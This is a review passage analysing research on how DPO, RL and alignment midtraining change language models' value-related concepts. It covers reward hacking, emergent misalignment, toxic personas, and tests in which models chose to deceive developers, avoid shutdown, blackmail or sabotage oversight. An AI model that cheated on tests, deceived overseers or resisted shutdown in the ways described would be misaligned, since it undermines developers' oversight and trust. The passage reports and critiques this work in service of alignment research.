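DPO barely changed these neurons' weights. Every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$. For example, if that shift lowers $k_i \cdot x$ from 0.8 to −0.2, the neuron becomes nearly inactive even though its own weights are the same. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. They suspect the changes were so small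 and widespread because DPO keeps the model close to the reference.

They also reversed the effect of training by multiplying $k_i$ by ten for just seven toxic neurons, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458, close to its value before DPO. They describe this as enlarging the region of inputs that activates the neurons, but it doesn't change which inputs make $k_i \cdot x$ positive. It makes the neurons respond at least ten times as strongly to inputs that still activate them. The same change would probably make the original model more toxic too. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the neurons still work, but weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by avoiding them.

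In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether quieter toxic neurons explain all of DPO's effect on toxicity. In each pre-DPO model, they gave only the 256 most toxic neurons their post-DPO activations. This achieved 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

The rest of the effect was spread across the feed-forward layers. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, while nearly all the others contributed more, and the small changes added up to a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues transferred the activations of all the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in Llama and Gemma. This could outdo DPO because it left out the neurons that contributed more.

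This corrects the explanation of how DPO works, but still supports the view that DPO changes how a model uses its concepts more than it changes the concepts themselves. Training barely changed the weights that produce toxic text. However, both studies examined how a model produces toxic text. A model could keep that ability but get worse at recognising toxicity in what it reads, and checking for this would require a separate test with a refitted probe.

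### When a model learns to exploit the reward

Rewards can also favour bad behaviour by accident. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that earns reward without doing the intended task, such as special-casing a program's tests. Rewarding the shortcut may also change the model's value-related concepts more broadly.

Value-related concepts may not stay intact under reward training. Elcock and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, among evidence that exploitable rewards can lead to broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports related results from OpenAI. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems became more likely to deceive, hallucinate and sabotage oversight, but they scored 0% on the paper's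 main misalignment test, which checks for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

A more extreme reward had broader effects. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grading model that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. After training in several of these domains, o3-mini also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Models rewarded for accurate answers did not become misaligned in this way.

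This is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 by using SFT to train models on insecure code. Finding it in RL is informative because a reward is only one number per answer, whereas an SFT example specifies every word. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They suggest that the representation is a persona, a consistent character that the model learned to imitate from its pretraining text. A made-up example shows how a narrow reward could strengthen a persona. Suppose a model writes as a malicious character 1% of the time and as a helpful assistant the rest. The character writes insecure code half the time and the assistant 1% of the time. The character then produces

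$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 34\%$$

of the insecure code. A reward for insecure code therefore reinforces the malicious character about 34 times as often as its share of answers would suggest. If users instead ask for insecure code to teach a security class, both characters would supply it, and the malicious one would produce only 1%. This fits a control by Betley and colleagues, in which the same code caused much less misalignment when the prompts presented it as teaching material.

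The example also suggests why the starting model should matter more in RL than in SFT. In RL, a character has to appear in the model's own samples before the reward can reinforce it. Misalignment in the RL experiments was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never had safety training, whereas safety training made no meaningful difference in SFT, where the examples supply the bad answers. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

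Reward hacking may also leave traces in the weight updates. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of these updates changed much more in runs that exploited the reward than in clean runs. Confining the gradients to directions from a clean reference delayed the exploitation. These findings could help developers catch or slow reward hacking, but they don't show whether the concepts changed.

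### New personas or new uses for old ones

Wang and colleagues studied what changed inside GPT-4o when supervised fine-tuning on bad advice made it misaligned. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations on some of its pretraining data. They ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much more active they became in the misaligned models, then tested the top 1,000 by steering. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several other features represented sarcasm.

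These results suggest that training changed how the model used concepts it already had. A feature for villainous speech already existed, and training made it more active in answers to ordinary questions. Good behaviour was also easy to restore. A misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after 35 steps of SFT on secure code, and 0.5% of the time after the same amount of training on correct health advice.

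However, an autoencoder with a fixed set of features can't reveal a feature that training created. The analysis also covered mainly SFT models. For o3-mini, the evidence about personas comes from its written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or AntiGPT after training on bad answers.

Later SFT studies found a similar pattern. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training four open models amplified features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and suppressed features for safety and the assistant's identity. Pretraining documents that matched the most influential features often contained stories about villains and domination, so the choice of pretraining text may affect which personas later training can strengthen.

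Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona before any harmful training. He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics. Removing those directions from the model's activations while training it on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

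Removing the directions gives stronger causal evidence than observing that a feature becomes more active. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, and it may have prevented misalignment that way. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the difference in the model's answers between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as educational. Insecure code led to misalignment in 1.8 to 5.2% of answers, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the educational version, which is the opposite of what the persona explanation would predict.

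Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages models' representations of personas. They had models answer a morality questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after SFT on secure code and 73% after SFT on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly in the same role. In a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, activations for different personas varied along fewer directions after insecure code than after secure code.

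The behavioural evidence for some loss of detail is good, although much of the inconsistency also appeared after training on secure code. The internal evidence is harder to interpret because Costa and Vicente used the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. This ratio can fall even when no distinction disappears. With ten directions of variance 1, it is 10, but if one variance grows to 10, it falls to 3.3. A stronger contrast between good and evil characters could therefore look like a collapse. Refitted probes for particular traits would help to show whether the model lost distinctions between traits or only strengthened that contrast.

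### A direction for things going well

All these rewards had an obvious link to good or bad conduct. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to remove that link by training language models in a maze made of emoji. In one version, the model was rewarded for reaching a ruler and penalized for reaching a rolodex, while a receipt was neutral. The researchers also swapped the emoji so that the results would not depend on any one emoji's meaning.

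The vector for each kind of tile was the model's average activation after training for moves towards that kind, minus the average for the other kinds. The vector for punished moves was similar to the vectors for negative emotions. Adding it to the model's activations on unrelated tasks made the model express more uncertainty, describe itself more negatively, refuse more often and keep abandoning its line of reasoning. The vector for rewarded moves had the opposite effects and was also more active on correct answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions than on wrong ones.

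Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis, meaning a representation of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything. The vectors had the same effects in models never trained in the maze, and similar effects appeared in models with no post-training. Maze training had therefore linked certain moves to a direction that already existed. Most of the effects remained when the researchers replaced RL with SFT, so this link does not depend on a reward gradient.

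The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, but some of that opposition comes from how Han and colleagues built them. If the averages for the three kinds of tile are equally far apart, subtracting the other two from each gives a cosine similarity of −0.5. An unfinished replication on Hugging Face, *functional wellbeing*, reports −0.86 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but only −0.54 for a 4-billion-parameter one, which is barely beyond that baseline if the replication built its vectors the same way. A Llama model that never mastered the maze scored +0.09. Han and colleagues also measured each vector from the neutral tile alone, which removes the built-in opposition, and the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

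Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a related direction without any maze training. "Value" here means expected success, as in reinforcement learning, not ethical value. They wrote conversations where a model must rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. In paragraphs where the model has worked out the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the required feature from the average after it. The resulting direction in Qwen3-8B was more active when the model was confident. Adding it made the model less likely to reconsider its approach to a math problem.

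Preference training changed what the value direction responded to. The researchers used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", in a list of options. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest internal value rose from 21%, close to chance, to 36.2%. When the trained models used their preferred word to name variables in a program, they also wrote fewer comments and explanations, as they did when the researchers added the value direction.

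Jiang and colleagues found no similar increase when the preferred word appeared in the user's prompt, so the direction seems to represent the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than its preference for the word. Most of their results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and they didn't determine whether the direction arises in pretraining or post-training.

The maze and word experiments both fit the expectation that reward attaches behaviour to concepts a model already has. The maze vectors also affected refusal, which suggests how a reward with no ethical content might influence ethical behaviour. That influence may be weak in ordinary training, since the RLVR runs of Elcock and colleagues rewarded correct answers throughout and changed refusal very little.

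### Intact concepts and intact use

A model needs an intact concept to act on a value, but it can behave very differently with the same concept. Let $c$ be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and suppose the model refuses with probability $\sigma(wc + b)$. With $w = 4$ and $b = 0$, it refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Rewarding it for answering everything might lower $b$ to −8, so that it refuses only 2% of harmful requests. Training might instead change $w$ to −4 and leave $b$ at 0, so that it helps mainly with harmful requests. A probe for $c$ would work equally well in all three cases, because only $w$ and $b$ differ.

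Bad behaviour can even depend on an intact concept. On a test with four options per question, a model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones will score about 25%. A model that scores 5% must still represent which answers are correct, because it systematically avoids them. Rewarding wrong answers on such a test would therefore change how the network uses its concept of truth, but would help to preserve the concept itself, just as rewarding right answers would.

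Developers may still be able to use an intact concept to monitor a model, even though it doesn't secure good behaviour. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into GPT-4o's training data. With as little as 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. At higher proportions, misalignment also appeared in its answers.

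## Values taught by prediction before reinforcement learning

If models learn personas from their pretraining text, developers may be able to shape those personas by writing some of the text themselves. Alignment pretraining adds documents about how an AI should behave, and why, to the text a model learns to predict. Alignment midtraining does the same in a shorter stage between ordinary pretraining and post-training. The documents resemble news articles, research papers or stories, and the model trains on them with the usual next-token loss. PPO-ptx keeps a predictive loss during reinforcement learning, but training on these documents ends before reinforcement learning starts, so whatever they taught the model has to survive without further support.

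### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. Their training data differed only in its content about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and explains its decision.

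Each test question offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Text about AI | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
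| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The last column is the better evidence, because the researchers wrote no documents for those scenarios. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI.

All four models then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The effect therefore survived supervised and preference tuning, but this is not evidence that it would survive RL, because in both stages the models learned from fixed texts and never from rewards for their own answers. Tice and colleagues did not test RLVR.

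After post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. This complicates the idea that models simply adopt the behavior described in their training data. Perhaps documents about either good or bad AI behavior gave the models a clearer concept of misalignment, which post-training could then teach them to avoid.

### How later tuning can undo it

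There is a theoretical argument for teaching values early. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data and derive a rule resembling Hooke's law for springs. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

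$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\;\Delta D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,\mathcal{D}_i\big) \approx \text{constant}.$$

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Values in the pretraining data should therefore last longer.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on the old and new data together. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new data, and no term in the loss preserves what it learned from the old data, however much of it there was. The theorem also doesn't cover learning from reward.

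Ji and colleagues also report a "rebound", in which more deeply aligned models revert faster. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models in these experiments that were trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. Either a spring-like pull towards pretraining or the ordinary SFT loss could explain this. A strongly aligned model gives bad answers very low probability, so training on them with the SFT loss produces large gradients from the start.

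Values taught through documents can also fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage had disappeared after 5,000 unrelated instruction-tuning examples.

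The documents contained about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only about 0.2 million, so the initial gap may be due more to the amount of text than to its form. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tried a stage of RL from AI feedback but dropped it because it did not affect their results. Without more detail, we can infer little from this about whether compassion would survive RL.

The number of documents might explain why these values faded while those in Tice and colleagues' models lasted, but it can't be the only factor. When Tice and colleagues added documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on about ten times as many documents throughout pretraining.

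### The same documents before RLVR

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the documents from Tice and colleagues on a larger model similar to the reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

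On the two-option questions, the models still ranked in the expected order after RL, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In realistic chats, the two midtrained models behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the model that had read neither set. When the models acted as agents and could cheat on programming tasks or secretly break rules, all three had similar average scores.

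OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear during reasoning training. The lasting gap on the two-option questions suggests more narrowly that RLVR preserved the effect in situations similar to those in the documents, but that it did not extend to very different ones. The chat results also fit the idea that training on text about misalignment, in any form, makes the concept easier to reinforce later.

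*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports a small check on coding ability in which a midtrained model kept a lead of about two points during 20 steps of GRPO. The result is inconclusive about values because the run used a single seed, was too short to measure a gain from RL, and tested a skill rather than a value.

### A charter for shipping clerks

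In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) designed a test where two motives usually lead to the same action. The model is a clerk in an invented world who assigns trading crews to voyages. It can pick the cheapest crew, a motive called Coin, or follow a Charter whose rules don't involve price. To qualify under the Charter, a crew must have enough skill, fewer than three voyages that week and any required specialty. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest assignments that year, and further rules break ties.

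The researchers midtrained models on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. After general instruction tuning, each model learned the task by SFT on 8,192 ambiguous examples, in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the Charter. The test used cases where following the Charter and maximising profit led to different choices. In some runs, 164 of the training examples (2%) also had this conflict, and the answer followed one of the two motives. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the Charter after midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents.

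| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

With ambiguous examples only, the documents largely determined the model's motive. Just 164 conflicting examples then undid most of the effect of the Charter documents, reducing their advantage over the control from 53 points to 8. Using a billion tokens of documents raised the result from 13% to only 17%. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that the larger dataset determines the model's motive.

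After training with 2% Charter examples, the Coin model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's choice, 46% to 38%. Baines and colleagues therefore overstate the result for this model when they say the small dose reverses the preference in either direction.

The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the SFT examples always followed the Charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with Charter midtraining and 19% without it, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model complied 37% and 26% of the time. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on ambiguous examples, documents with worked examples raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the Charter raised them to 37%.

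A similar problem occurred in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4. During SFT on programs that used some of its rules, the models became less likely to follow the rules that appeared only in the midtraining documents.

### Replacing SFT with RL

For the comparison with RL, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason before answering. They midtrained the base version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B and added the resulting change in weights to the public instruction-tuned version. They then trained this model on the ambiguous task, using either SFT or GRPO with a reward for the correct assignment. The reward was the same whichever of the two motives the model acted on.

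When the model answered without thinking first, Charter midtraining increased Charter choices by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after RL. After RL, both the midtrained model and the control favoured the cheapest crew. When the model thought first, midtraining gave a moderate advantage before RL, and 256 steps of RL reduced it only slightly.

The large drop is therefore evidence about only one way of running RL. Its size is also uncertain. In the paper's full results, what appear to be the same SFT models followed the Charter 40% and 20% of the time, a gap of 20 points instead of 34. The control also had less midtraining (50 million tokens compared with 190 million), and most conditions in the study had only one training run.

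After RL with thinking, the Charter model often used the Charter in its written reasoning to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues conclude that the model can still retrieve what it learned in midtraining, but post-training changes how the motive generalises. They could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

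### When the reward agrees with the documents

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI behaving admirably. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions. After a small amount of ordinary chat training, the best mixture had reduced the blackmail rate in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail.

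To test whether such gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only generic SFT. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, and then one received the same generic SFT, one received SFT on harmlessness, and one received SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL in environments that targeted harmlessness. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from Anthropic, reports that the versions that were more aligned at the start stayed more aligned throughout the run. Kutasov and colleagues found that RL added to the gains.

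Baines and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the effects of midtraining can persist through RL. The two results are compatible because the experiments rewarded different things. In the Claude experiment, the reward favoured harmless behaviour, so it supported the values in the documents. In the shipping task, the model received the same reward for following the Charter as for finding the cheapest crew, so the reward did nothing to keep the Charter as the model's motive.

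The tests also differed in how closely they resembled the RL training. Baines and colleagues rewarded the model for assigning crews and then tested it on the same task, so RL could directly strengthen a rival way of making that decision. Kutasov and colleagues used RL mainly on harmful requests and tested for blackmail and sabotage in very different situations, where the reward could less easily reinforce a competing motive.

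The documents also had to teach different things. Claude's constitution describes values that appear often in the human writing a model is trained on, and a general reluctance to harm people is enough to avoid blackmail. The Charter is an invented procedure that the model must remember and apply step by step. Explanations may have helped too. In a separate SFT experiment on Claude, about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%.

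The Claude result therefore shows that values taught by prediction can last through RL that rewards similar values. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. A more demanding test would put the same four versions through RL with a reward that neither favours nor penalises those values, as in the shipping task, or with one that favours misconduct.

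### When the reward favours misconduct

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did use a harmful reward, but they wanted to contain bad behaviour rather than prevent it. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a quarantine mode, marked by an invented token. They then used GRPO to reward dangerous advice, with that token in every system prompt, and tested the model without the token.

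Models without such preparation gave misaligned answers to nearly every question, including questions unrelated to the training. Models that had read about several kinds of misconduct in quarantine mode showed almost no misalignment outside that mode in any run. Documents that linked the token to harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, did not reliably keep the misconduct from spreading, so the meaning of the documents mattered. An association learned by prediction can apparently survive RL and influence how RL's effects spread.

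However, the containment was fragile. When O'Brien and colleagues also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, misconduct became partly tied to those instructions, even without the token. In the SFT version of the experiment, telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The method worked poorly on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion. Overall, it did no better than inoculation prompting, which uses no documents and instead tells the model during training that it is supposed to behave badly.

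The invented token gave these models a cue that linked each RL example to the documents. The prompts in the shipping task had no comparable cue, which might help explain why the Charter had less influence. But a cue may not be enough. Baines and colleagues found that reminding SFT-trained models to follow the Charter by name made no significant difference, and that only listing the rules did.

### How a small change can switch the motive

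A model can change its motive without changing any of its answers to the training prompts. RL could therefore erase a motive that SFT left in place, even though RL usually changes a model's outputs and representations less than SFT does.

A simplified clerk chooses between two crews, giving weight $a$ to the Charter and weight $b$ to a low price. In an ambiguous case, the crew favored under the Charter is also the cheaper one, and the clerk picks it with probability $\sigma(a+b)$. When the two motives conflict, the clerk follows the Charter with probability $\sigma(a-b)$.

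| | $a$ | $b$ | Correct on ambiguous cases | Follows the Charter in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| After | 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |

The two clerks give identical answers on every ambiguous case, so a KL penalty on those prompts would not prevent the switch. Both concepts stay intact, and only their influence on behaviour changes.

The example also suggests why 164 conflicting examples had so much influence. An ambiguous example raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The other 8,028 examples therefore don't favor the Charter over the competing motive, and the 164 determine which motive ends up stronger.

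Every training case in the RL experiment was ambiguous, so something else must have favoured price. Finding the cheapest crew may be easier than applying the Charter. If a model that answers immediately often misapplies the Charter, using price earns reward more consistently, and training strengthens $b$ more than $a$. Thinking first would make the Charter easier to apply, which fits its smaller loss of influence in that condition. However, SFT should also favour the more reliable method, so this can't fully explain why the Charter lost more influence under RL. Nobody has yet measured how much weight these models give each motive internally.

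Asking a model about its values may not reveal such a switch. Baines and colleagues compared the GLM model trained only on ambiguous examples with the one whose examples included 2% favouring Coin. In conversation, the two models showed similar knowledge of the Charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about equally often. When assigning crews, the first followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second 13%.
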